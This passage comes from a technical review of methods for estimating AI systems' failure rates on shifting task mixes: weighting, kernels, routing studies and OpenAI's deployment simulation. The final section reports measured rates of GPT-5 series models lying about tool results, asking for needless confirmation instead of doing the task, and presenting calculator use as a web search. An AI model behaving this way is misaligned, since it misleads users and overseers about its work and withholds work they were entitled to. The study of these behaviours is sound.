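BIS seems to have beaten the unweighted average by about 0.6 points at its best clipping level and done worse at every other level. Shi and colleagues chose that level using these same eight errors, which a developer with ungraded new tasks could not do. In the last row, a different density model produced useless weights from the same embeddings, which suggests that density ratios in 768 dimensions can be unreliable.

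Results on other measures of the code are less encouraging. Estimates of a security score were all off by about 4 points, with negative errors in one direction and positive errors in the other. An unweighted average would again give roughly the same errors, so the weights apparently did little. The method also needs a lot of data. With 100 problems in each pool, the average CodeBLEU error was 10 points. Chance alone would make two random samples of 100 scores between 0 and 1 differ by less than 6 points on average, however widely the scores varied, so much of that error must come from the weights.

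Shi and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if there is overlap and the density ratios are the true ones, without clipping. They acknowledge that clipping can introduce bias. In the running example, clipping at the 90th percentile cuts the weight of agent tasks from 4 to about 1.5, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 5.5 to 4.0 per cent. The standard error falls from 1.27 to 0.83 points, but the total error rises to 1.7 points.

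Overlap was probably good in this experiment, since both pools consist of similar coding problems. Shi and colleagues have not tested the method across programming languages or very different kinds of work, and they expect a few records to receive most of the weight when prompts have little in common.

### Similar wording or similar results

A kernel avoids the need to estimate two densities. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome on a new prompt from graded prompts near it. With graded prompts $X$, outcomes $y$, a prior guess $\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction is

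$$\hat m(x) = \mu(x) + k(x,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}\big(y-\mu(X)\big).$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes, like the Nadaraya-Watson formula, but it differs in two ways. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of records that duplicate one another, so ten copies of a prompt do not count as ten independent results. When no graded prompt is similar, the prediction returns to the prior guess instead of relying on dissimilar ones. The average of the predictions over all prompts is the estimated failure rate. The method also selects the next prompt to grade by finding the one that would most reduce the uncertainty of that average.

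They tried several versions on nine datasets of reasoning, knowledge and safety questions, grading 1 per cent of each. The table shows averages of the errors they report for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Information used besides the new grades | Average error (points) | Datasets on which it beat a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 6.7 | – |
| Prompt embeddings, not tuned on past results | 7.1 | 6 of 9 |
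| Prompt embeddings tuned on other benchmarks | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
| Other models' results on the same questions | 1.9 | 9 of 9 |

Huang and colleagues highlight the six wins out of nine as evidence that similarity between prompts carries over to a new benchmark. But the version that won six used a fixed prior guess of 50 per cent and an off-the-shelf embedding, so it drew on little or no information from past benchmarks. The version tuned on those benchmarks won on only four. One dataset of safety judgements, where the errors were about 25 points, makes both averages worse, and results for a single model depend a lot on chance. Even so, there is no sign here that tuning on old benchmarks made text similarity more useful on a new one.

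Results from other models on the same questions were far more informative. Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, had found something similar in a small trial. They grouped questions into clusters, tested a model only on the question nearest the centre of each, and weighted its results by cluster size. The average error was 21 points when they clustered questions by the meaning of the text, and 3.5 when they clustered them by which earlier models had answered correctly.

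They built their full method on that second measure, borrowing from systems that recommend films to people with similar tastes. Each question is represented by earlier models' results on it, and two questions are similar if the same models tend to succeed on both. The new model answers between 10 and 50 per cent of the questions. For most of the rest, the method averages the new model's results on the three most similar questions it did answer. If those three are not similar enough, the method uses the results of similar models instead. Questions that nearly all earlier models got right, or nearly all got wrong, receive the earlier models' average.

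Zhong and colleagues tested this on 395 models, using the earlier releases as past records and the later ones as new models. Their method had the lowest error of the five they compared, on both the knowledge test MMLU and a wider set of benchmarks, though simple clustering by past results came close.

A developer facing new user requests cannot easily copy this. The similarity measure needs graded answers from many earlier models to the same questions, and the new requests have none. The developer could run old models on them, but someone would still have to grade the answers. For genuinely new tasks only the text and other ungraded features are available. (Studies of routing, which pick a model for each prompt from results on similar prompts, test the value of text more directly.)

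### Why predictions fail for better models

The past-results approach is part of a wider effort to shorten benchmarks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) concluded that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions. Their setting involves a new model and existing questions, as when a developer has just updated a system and wants to use records from earlier versions.

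*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method was given complete results for some models and at most 50 answers from each new one. One test split the models at random, while the other took past records from the weakest half of the models and used the best 30 per cent as the new models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods, with a further column for 200 answers.

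| Method | Similar models, 50 answers | Better models, 50 answers | Better models, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Cluster centres, weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Best method from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with AIPW correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from past models how results on the sampled questions relate to the full score. It was among the best methods when the new models resembled the old ones, but among the worst when the new models were better than the old ones. Quadrupling the number of answers barely helped, because the problem was bias. Since the data included only weak models, the regression probably predicted scores too close to theirs. Weighting by cluster size, the method in the table most like similarity weighting,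 did slightly worse than a random sample in every column.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the exception. It uses past models to predict the new model's result on each question, but only as a correction to the new model's own average:

$$\hat R = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \big(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}}\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average prediction. If the predictions suggest that the sampled questions are easier than the rest, the estimate goes down. This is the regression correction from the theory of matching, with fresh grades in place of old ones, so bad predictions again add little bias. For better models it cut the error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, by an average of 13 per cent with 50 answers but only 2 per cent with 200.

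Later studies found largely similar results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the test on seven datasets, and a random sample also beat every method except AIPW when the new models were stronger than the old ones. On the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports average errors of 3.9 points for a random sample, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.0 for cluster centres, across samples of 2 to 50 per cent of the questions.

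Predictions of a whole benchmark score from other benchmark scores seem to stay accurate better when new models are released. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though 77 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. For each of 27 newly released models, they predicted its other scores using only five of its own scores and data from before its release, with a median error of 4.8 points.

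That is a respectable result, since they note that changing the evaluation program alone can move a score by more than 5 points. It also fits the experience of weather forecasters, who did best when they matched on a few variables. But an error of that size would be almost as large as the 5.5 per cent failure rate in the running example. The releases are in time order but the benchmarks are fixed, so the test covers changes in the models but not in the tasks.

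### Adding cheap signals to a small set of grades

AIPW applies one correction to a whole benchmark. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines the same kind of correction with a kernel. Its method, LACE, estimates how a model's accuracy varies along a profile the analyst chooses beforehand, such as problem difficulty. The kernel compares problems on that profile alone.

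The analyst has grades for a few items but cheap signals for all of them. The signals include scores from another model acting as judge, comparisons with other models' answers, and the model's stated confidence. Let $z$ be a value of the profile, $L$ the graded items and $T$ the whole pool. With bars for kernel-weighted averages near $z$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta(z) = \bar Y_L(z) - \hat\beta(z)^{\top}\big\{\bar S_L(z) - \bar S_T(z)\big\}.$$

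Suppose the model solved 60 per cent of the graded problems at the highest difficulty. The judge's average score was 0.70 on those problems and 0.64 on all problems of that difficulty, so the graded ones were probably a little easier than average. If $\hat\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate falls by 3 points to 57 per cent.

Subtracting the local average, which the paper calls centring, means that the judge need not be accurate. If the judge scores every item 0.1 too high, the difference is still 0.06. The coefficient $\hat\beta(z)$, which LACE estimates from the graded items, mainly affects the variance. If the signals are unrelated to correctness at that difficulty, the coefficient shrinks towards zero and the estimate becomes the ordinary kernel average.

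How much the signals help depends on $R^2(z)$, the share of the variation in correctness near $z$ that they explain, and on the graded fraction $\pi$:

$$\text{gain}(z) = \frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)\,R^2(z)}.$$

When a fraction $\pi = 0.1$ of the items is graded and the signals explain half the variation, the variance falls by a factor of 1.8. Even perfect signals cannot raise this gain above $1/\pi = 10$, because the pool of items is finite.

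Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested LACE on eight benchmarks of 500 items each, with three models and 50, 100 or 200 grades. They measured relative efficiency, the mean squared error of the kernel average from grades alone divided by that of LACE. Relative efficiency averaged 5.5 across the 72 combinations and ranged from 2.73 to 11.03. LACE was the best method in every combination, and the runner-up averaged 2.6. They used the same bandwidth and other settings throughout, so these gains, unlike those of BIS, do not depend on tuning to each result.

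The gains would be smaller for a developer who cares about tasks beyond the 500 in the pool. With 200 grades, the formula caps the gain at 2.5, but the measured average was 5.4. The measured figure is higher because the experiment calculated error against accuracy on those 500 tasks, which removes the uncertainty about how well they represent other tasks. Signals good enough to give a gain of 5.4 on that measure would give roughly 2.0 for the wider population of tasks with 200 grades, or 3.7 with 50.

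The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also much stronger than the models under test (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B). A developer testing a frontier model may have no stronger judge, and the signals would then probably explain less.

The baseline in this experiment was already a kernel estimate, so the results show the value of the cheap signals, not of similarity weights. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also derive the estimator closest to a developer's problem, but do not test it on benchmark data. It weights each item by the density ratio for its profile value, so that the estimate applies to the mix of tasks in deployment. Their theory assumes that the ratio is known and bounded, and that behaviour at a given profile value stays the same. The theory does not cover smoothing over full embeddings, and they suggest using a few dimensions chosen in advance instead.

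LACE requires the graded items to be chosen at random. Old evaluation records may not meet this requirement, since staff often grade conversations that someone has flagged. In an example with real conversations from *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. The estimates stayed biased however large the sample grew, and the error bars were too narrow. Weights based on the task alone would not correct this, because failed and successful attempts at the same task would get equal weight.

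### Using the model's own confidence

Another way to estimate a model's accuracy on new tasks, without measuring similarity, is to average the probabilities it gives that its answers are correct. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) lists several sources for these probabilities, including the likelihood of the words in the answer, the model's stated confidence, and how often repeated attempts agree.

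Raw confidence is usually too high, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. The common remedies use graded old tasks to adjust it:

- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence on the old tasks matches accuracy there.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the cut-off for which the share of old tasks above it equals the old accuracy. The share of new tasks above the same cut-off is the estimate.
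- Difference of confidences (DoC) uses the drop in average confidence between old and new tasks to estimate the drop in accuracy.

All three can fail when the task mix shifts. Suppose that, in the running example, the model's adjusted confidence implies failure rates of 1.6 per cent on short questions, 4.4 per cent on coding help and 5 per cent on agent tasks. The average over the old mix is 2.5 per cent, which matches the true rate, so checking against the old records would reveal no error. On the present mix, the estimate would be 3.8 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent, because the model is overconfident on agent tasks and those have become more common.

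*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) and confidence-based accuracy estimates both get worse when the data shift. Li and colleagues cut estimation error by 43 per cent on real-world classification tasks by adjusting each class of prediction separately. Their tests used images, though, and a language model's free-form answers do not fall into a fixed set of classes.

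Some evidence comes from language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an adjustment based on agreement between answers. When the language of the problems changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points with the adjustment, compared with 14 for raw word probabilities. Another version worked well without a change in the problems, but did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of maths problem changed.

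A model's confidence in an answer is also largely unrelated to many behaviours developers want to measure. For example, a model can have high confidence in a correct answer to a request it should have refused. For accuracy, confidence is safer as one of LACE's easily collected signals than as an estimate on its own, because LACE then uses fresh grades to correct its errors.

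## Experiments on whether similar prompts get similar results

Similarity weights based on the text of requests work only if a system fails about equally often on tasks with similar texts. Studies of routing test this fairly directly. A router is a program that chooses which of several language models should answer each query, often to save money by sending easy queries to cheap models. A nearest-neighbour router finds the past queries most similar to the new one, averages each model's scores on them to predict its score on the new query, and picks the model with the best predicted score for its price. Each prediction is the nearest-neighbour estimate $\hat m_k(x)$ for that model.

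### Nearest neighbours as routers

*ROUTERBENCH* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) collected about 405,000 graded answers from 11 models to test such routers. The nearest-neighbour router matched the best single models at a similar or lower cost. But it did not clearly beat a baseline that ignores the query's content and randomly assigns a fixed share of queries to each model. Across six datasets, the learned routers beat this baseline on two, roughly matched it on two and did worse on two.

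They did clearly better than the baseline on 800 real queries from a search company. Only some of the models could search the web, and a word such as "2024" in a query was a good clue that it needed a search. Text similarity helps when the text contains the reason one model succeeds and another fails.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared nearest neighbours with more elaborate routers, including neural networks, all using the same 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. Li scored each router by the area under its curve of performance against cost, scaled to a maximum of 100. Over ten text benchmarks, nearest neighbours with $k=100$ averaged 52.7, compared with 53.1 for linear regression and 51.7 for a simple neural network. Random choice scored 40.4, and an oracle, a perfect router that is given each model's results in advance, scored 64.9.

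Li then trained each router on one of RouterBench's six datasets and tested it on the others, which cover subjects as different as school maths, coding and common sense.

| Router | Same dataset | Other datasets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 73.53 | 70.41 | 3.13 |
| Linear regression | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Simple neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 |
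| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

Nearest neighbours with $k=100$ lost the least, but this doesn't show that old records give accurate success rates on new tasks, because a router only has to put the models in the right order. If the old queries are easier than the new ones, the neighbours might predict success rates of 90 and 80 per cent for two models whose true rates are 60 and 50 per cent. The router would still pick the better model, although both estimates would be 30 points too high. A router that had only learned which models are strong for their price would also lose little on unfamiliar queries.

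This seems to be much of what the routers learned. Li also tested versions that choose a model directly, without predicting scores. When the setting favoured performance over cost, nearest neighbours with $k=100$ and three other routers all had the same score, to two decimals, on five of the six datasets. They probably all chose the same model for nearly every query.

### A ceiling that routers share

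Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *The Routing Plateau*, covering 21 routing methods, six embedding models and five benchmarks. When cost was ignored, the best method averaged 77.01 per cent accuracy and nearest neighbours averaged 76.95. In the comparisons they could test, they found no significant difference between any two of the top five methods on any benchmark. The best combinations of method and embedding were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

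Most of that gap came from hard queries, meaning those that only a few of the available models answer correctly (at most three, or 30 per cent of them if that is more). Hard queries made up 9 to 43 per cent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 per cent of the gap. The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, although the correct answers to hard queries were spread more evenly across the models.

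Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, but this raised the average accuracy of eight trained routers by only 0.47 points. Switching to a larger embedding model as well, and training it further on the graded outcomes, brought the total gain to 1.24 points. The routers were still about 13 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, with the larger dataset and embedding model but without the further training, matched the average of those eight routers.

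An oracle is a demanding standard because its score includes lucky answers. If nine models each had an independent 50 per cent chance of answering a query correctly, at least one would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time, but no router could do better than 50 per cent. Lu and colleagues checked for luck by sampling ten answers from each model and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were. On the benchmark they tested, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent, so much of the gap between the oracle and the routers reflects stable differences between models that the routers fail to predict.

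Using the query text to choose a model helped much more on EmbedLLM than on RouterBench. On RouterBench, the figures imply that the best router was only about 0.1 points more accurate than always using the strongest model. On EmbedLLM, a benchmark with 112 models, the advantage was about 7 points, probably because a pool that large includes specialists, so knowing that a query is about medicine or code is enough to improve the choice.

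These results give limited support for using text similarity. Embeddings separate broad kinds of task, and a plain nearest-neighbour average exploits this about as well as any other method. Embeddings contain much less information about which individual queries a given model will fail.

### From choosing a model to estimating a rate

Routing experiments can also understate how useful text similarity is for estimating a behaviour rate. If an embedding shows that a query is hard for every model, that does not help a router choose between them, but a developer needs that information to estimate one system's failure rate. Routing accuracy does not measure this use, so neither good nor poor routing results carry over directly to estimating behaviour rates.

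Routers also have to decide before any model has answered, whereas a developer estimating the current failure rate usually has the system's answers and lacks only the grades. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested a program that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. Given the question and answer, the program scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 86.3% of the time. With the question left blank, it did so 80.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results suggest that the answers are valuable, although an answer often reveals what the question was, so the test doesn't cleanly separate their contributions. The results are still a good reason to compute distances from the request and response together.

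Judging a new response by its similarity to past ones should work best for behaviour that is apparent from the wording. Most refusals look alike, so a response that closely resembles old refusals is probably a refusal. Similarity should be less useful for judging whether code is correct, because a program with one wrong character can look almost identical to a correct one.

### When errors on single tasks cancel

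Random errors on individual tasks largely cancel in an average, but errors in the same direction do not. Lu and colleagues compared pairs of routers and found that the errors mostly cancelled. On one benchmark, two routers chose different models for between 16 and 70 per cent of queries, depending on the pair. Where their choices differed, exactly one of the two succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. These wins were split so evenly that the net advantage was only about half a point, and the routers had almost the same accuracy.

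But their test queries came from the same pool as the training queries. When the task mix shifts, errors can line up. Let $z$ be something that affects failure but not the measured distance. Suppose the developer matches each present task to old ones with the same $x$, and behaviour has not changed. If $q(z\mid x)$ and $p(z\mid x)$ are the old and present shares of $z$ among tasks that look alike, the estimate has an average error of

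$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_z \big(q(z\mid x)-p(z\mid x)\big)\,m(x,z).$$

In the running example, suppose that half of the old agent tasks involved editing one file and failed 5 per cent of the time, while the other half involved many files and failed 15 per cent of the time. The embedding does not separate the two kinds, so the estimate for every agent task is 10 per cent, which is too high for single-file tasks and too low for the others. If present agent tasks are still split evenly, the errors cancel. If four fifths of them now involve many files, the true failure rate for agent tasks is 13 per cent. The overall estimate is then 5.5 per cent, while the true overall rate is 6.7 per cent.

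The distance therefore only needs to include factors that affect failure and have become more or less common among tasks that look alike. Developers can often guess which factors these are, because they know which features they launched and which customers they gained.

### How a distance can fail

Most of the numbers in an embedding describe things unrelated to failure, and together they can outweigh the few that are related. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only one affects the failure rate. If a present task and an old record differ by two standard deviations in that coordinate, the difference adds 4 to the squared distance between them. The other 99 coordinates add about 198 on average, and this sum typically varies by about 24 between records. The irrelevant coordinates therefore determine almost entirely which records count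 as nearest.

Distances can also become nearly equal. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, a paper from a 1999 database conference, prove this under a broad condition. Let $d_D$ be the distance between a random record and a random new task in $D$ dimensions. If for some power $a>0$

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_D^{\,a})}{\big(\mathbb E\, d_D^{\,a}\big)^2}\to 0 \quad\text{as } D\to\infty,$$

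then the ratio of the farthest record's distance to the nearest record's distance tends to 1 for any fixed number of records. With the independent coordinates above and $a=2$, the fraction equals $2/D$. At 768 dimensions, the farthest of 1,000 records would be only about 15 per cent farther away than the nearest.

Kernel weighting is of little use with distances like these. If the bandwidth equals the typical distance, the nearest record gets only about 15 per cent more weight than the farthest, and the estimate is close to the full-history average. If the bandwidth is a tenth of the typical distance, the nearest record gets about a million times the weight of the farthest, so the estimate depends on a handful of records picked out by small and mostly irrelevant differences.

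Beyer and colleagues found that the contrast in distance between near and far points can fade with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Their theorem covers one example in which all the coordinates are correlated, so the effect does not require independent coordinates. But nearest neighbours remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the new task falls inside one, when a nearly exact match exists, or when the data lie along a line, regardless of the number of coordinates.

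Real embeddings fall in between. Li estimated the intrinsic dimension of the RouterBench query embeddings at roughly 2 to 28. Nearest neighbours should work well at the low end of that range, but at the high end the convergence rates discussed earlier make it unrealistic to fix poor estimates by adding more records.

Cosine similarity, the measure of closeness that Li used, raises a different concern. It measures the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

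$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The angle between two embeddings depends on the scale of each coordinate, and training does not always fix that scale. Some models use a text's embedding only by multiplying it with another learned list of numbers, such as one representing a language model. Making the first coordinate ten times larger in every text embedding and ten times smaller in every such list would leave all the predictions unchanged. But it would move two texts at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, raising their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.98. Training that directly compares texts by cosine similarity removes this freedom to rescale.

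Even a well-trained embedding can place a hard task next to an easy one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, warn that small variations in a task may lead to very different outcomes. One of their examples is an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are correct. If a model gets each addition wrong 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it fails the exercise about 40 per cent of the time. An embedding may well place this exercise close to one with a single addition, because both are about simple arithmetic.

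A change of wording matters for the estimate only if it changes the failure rate. A system that fails one time in ten will often succeed on one version of a request and fail on another by chance, and averaging takes care of that. (A prompt reworded to look less like a test may change the behaviour itself, which is a separate problem.)

### Better features and learned distances

One remedy is to replace the embedding with a few features that plausibly affect failure. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating a task's demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. The last scale would distinguish a task with one addition from a task with ten. A language model rated 16,108 test questions on every scale, and the team added a measure of how hard each answer is to guess.

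They then trained a random forest, a prediction method built from many decision trees, to predict from these 19 numbers whether a given model would succeed. It did better than predictors based on text embeddings and a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is stronger support for chosen features than a gain on familiar questions would be, because developers most need help with new tasks. But they did not test a kernel, and 19 independent features would still be too many for one to handle well. A developer could use only the few scales that matter most, or match tasks on the predicted risk of failure.

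Another remedy is to learn the distance from outcomes. A random forest does this as a by-product. Each tree divides the records by a series of questions, such as "does the task need more than eight steps?", and chooses questions that separate failures from successes. The records that end up in the same final group, or leaf, as a present task $x$ are its neighbours in that tree. With $B$ trees, and $L_b(x)$ for the set of records in the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$, the weight of record $i$ is

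$$w_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i\in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}.$$

The estimate $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$ is a weighted average of old outcomes, like the Nadaraya-Watson formula. Trees rarely split on features unrelated to failure, so those features have little effect on the weights. The developer should choose the splits with half of the records and average outcomes over the other half. Otherwise the trees will group failures that occurred together by chance, and the leaves will look more informative than they are.

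In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a router that applied random forests to text embeddings was less accurate than nearest neighbours on all five benchmarks, averaging 75.5 per cent against 77.0. They also retrained the embedding models on the graded outcomes for two benchmarks, but the best resulting routers beat nearest neighbours on the original embeddings by only 0.14 and 0.17 points. Together with the results of Zhou and colleagues, this suggests that a developer will gain more from improving the descriptions of tasks than from learning a better distance measure on the same text.

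Rare failures make learning harder still. The running example has only 25 failures in 1,000 records, so a forest with 19 features to choose from would easily find chance patterns in those failures. For a behaviour that occurs in a few cases per thousand, the developer probably needs to choose the features in advance.

### Plotting disagreement against distance

A developer can test a distance on old records before relying on it:

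1. Take graded records from a single system version and setting, and remove duplicates.
2. Pair each record with others at various distances, and sort the pairs into bands by distance. Give every record the same total weight in each band where it has partners, so that common tasks do not dominate.
3. In each band, compute the share of pairs with different outcomes, one a failure and the other a success.
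4. Shuffle the outcomes among the records many times and repeat step 3, to see how much the curve varies by chance.

If the distance is useful, close pairs should disagree less often than distant ones. For two tasks with failure rates $m_i$ and $m_j$ and independent outcomes, the chance of disagreement is

$$m_i(1-m_i)+m_j(1-m_j)+(m_i-m_j)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on how much the two rates differ. The others come from chance in the outcomes and remain even if the tasks are identical.

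For rare failures this makes the curve nearly flat. In the running example, two records picked at random disagree 4.88 per cent of the time, and two records of the same task type, with every record weighted equally, disagree 4.72 per cent of the time. The difference is small, but knowing the task type corrects the estimate from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. Half the difference is the variance of failure rates across task types, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Reporting the standard deviation shows what the distance captures much more clearly than reporting the raw disagreement.

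The shape of the curve also helps in choosing the bandwidth. If disagreement falls only among near-duplicates, a wide kernel will mix tasks with different failure rates. If the curve stays within the range of the shuffled curves, the test gives no evidence that similarity weights will improve on the full-history average, though it may lack power when there are few failures.

Li recommends a related check for routers. Li measured how strongly the models' scores on one query correlated with their scores on another, and averaged this agreement within bands of embedding distance. Average agreement fell steadily as distance grew, with correlations between the two of −0.82 and −0.88 on two datasets. Averaging hides most of the scatter, so these figures describe the trend and not how well distance predicts agreement for a particular pair. Models can also rank the same on an easy query as on a hard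 one, so someone estimating a failure rate should compare a single system's outcomes across queries.

Two quick checks can accompany the plot. Beyer and colleagues advise sampling typical queries to see whether their nearest neighbours are clearly closer than the farthest records. Li suggests watching the distance from each new query to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, since an unusually large distance means the records cover the region around that query poorly.

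Disagreement measures errors on individual tasks, but the overall estimate depends on whether those errors cancel. To check this, a developer can match each record from a later month with its nearest neighbours from an earlier one, subtract the earlier outcomes from the later one, and average the differences. If the errors cancel, the average should be near zero. If later tasks fail more often than their matches, either the distance measure misses something that has become more common or the system's behaviour has changed, and the developer can't tell which from this comparison.

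This check needs many grades to detect a small difference. In the example with one-file and many-file tasks, the later agent tasks fail 3 percentage points more often than their matches. With 400 later and 100 earlier agent records, the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so the developer would probably miss the difference. With ten times as many records in each group, the standard error would be about 1.1 points.

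## Observation of deployed systems

Checks like the last one need far more graded records than most developers have published. In OpenAI's work at that scale, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They did not weight records by similarity, but their results show how much of a forecast's error came from an outdated task mix, the part that similarity weights could remove.

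### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave before its release:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
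4. Have a language model grade each reply for every tracked behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

A replay measures the system's current behaviour on the old task mix. In the earlier notation, it estimates $\sum_x q(x)\,m_{\text{now}}(x)$, whereas similarity weights on old records estimate $\sum_x p(x)\,m_{\text{old}}(x)$. To see the difference, suppose that in the running example a new version cuts the failure rate on agent tasks from 10 to 5 per cent.

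| Estimate | Task mix | Behaviour | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of old records | old | old | 2.5% |
| Similarity weights on old records | present | old | 5.5% |
| Replay with equal weights | old | present | 2.0% |
| Replay with similarity weights | present | present | 3.5% |

Only the last row gives the true rate. Williams and colleagues used the method in the third row.

The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned. All are rare, with rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files. They replayed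 one reply per conversation because early trials with several turns gave no meaningful improvement.

### How good the forecasts were

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and froze revised forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

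The simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. As a baseline, Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Over all 27 cases, the replay was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

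Three of the baseline's six misses on the large changes were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any test prompt. Without extremism, the replay's advantage was much smaller. It was right in 9 of 10 cases, and the baseline was right in 7.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. A strong baseline, which takes very little effort, is to assume that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. Confirmation hacking means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

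| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

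Overall, the replay did not beat the old rates. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and a one-sided test of whether it was better gave p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a forecast made the observed count. For rare behaviours, the penalty for forecasting a rate $f$ when the true rate is $r$ is approximately

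$$r\ln\frac{r}{f} + f - r.$$

The same relative error therefore counts ten times as much for a behaviour that is ten times as common. In the total, the replay's gain on lying about tools nearly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for almost all of the remaining deficit.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the old rates do about equally well, with a median error that is also about 1.5. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes over the three releases is 0.91, but much of it arises because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. On GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the old rates.

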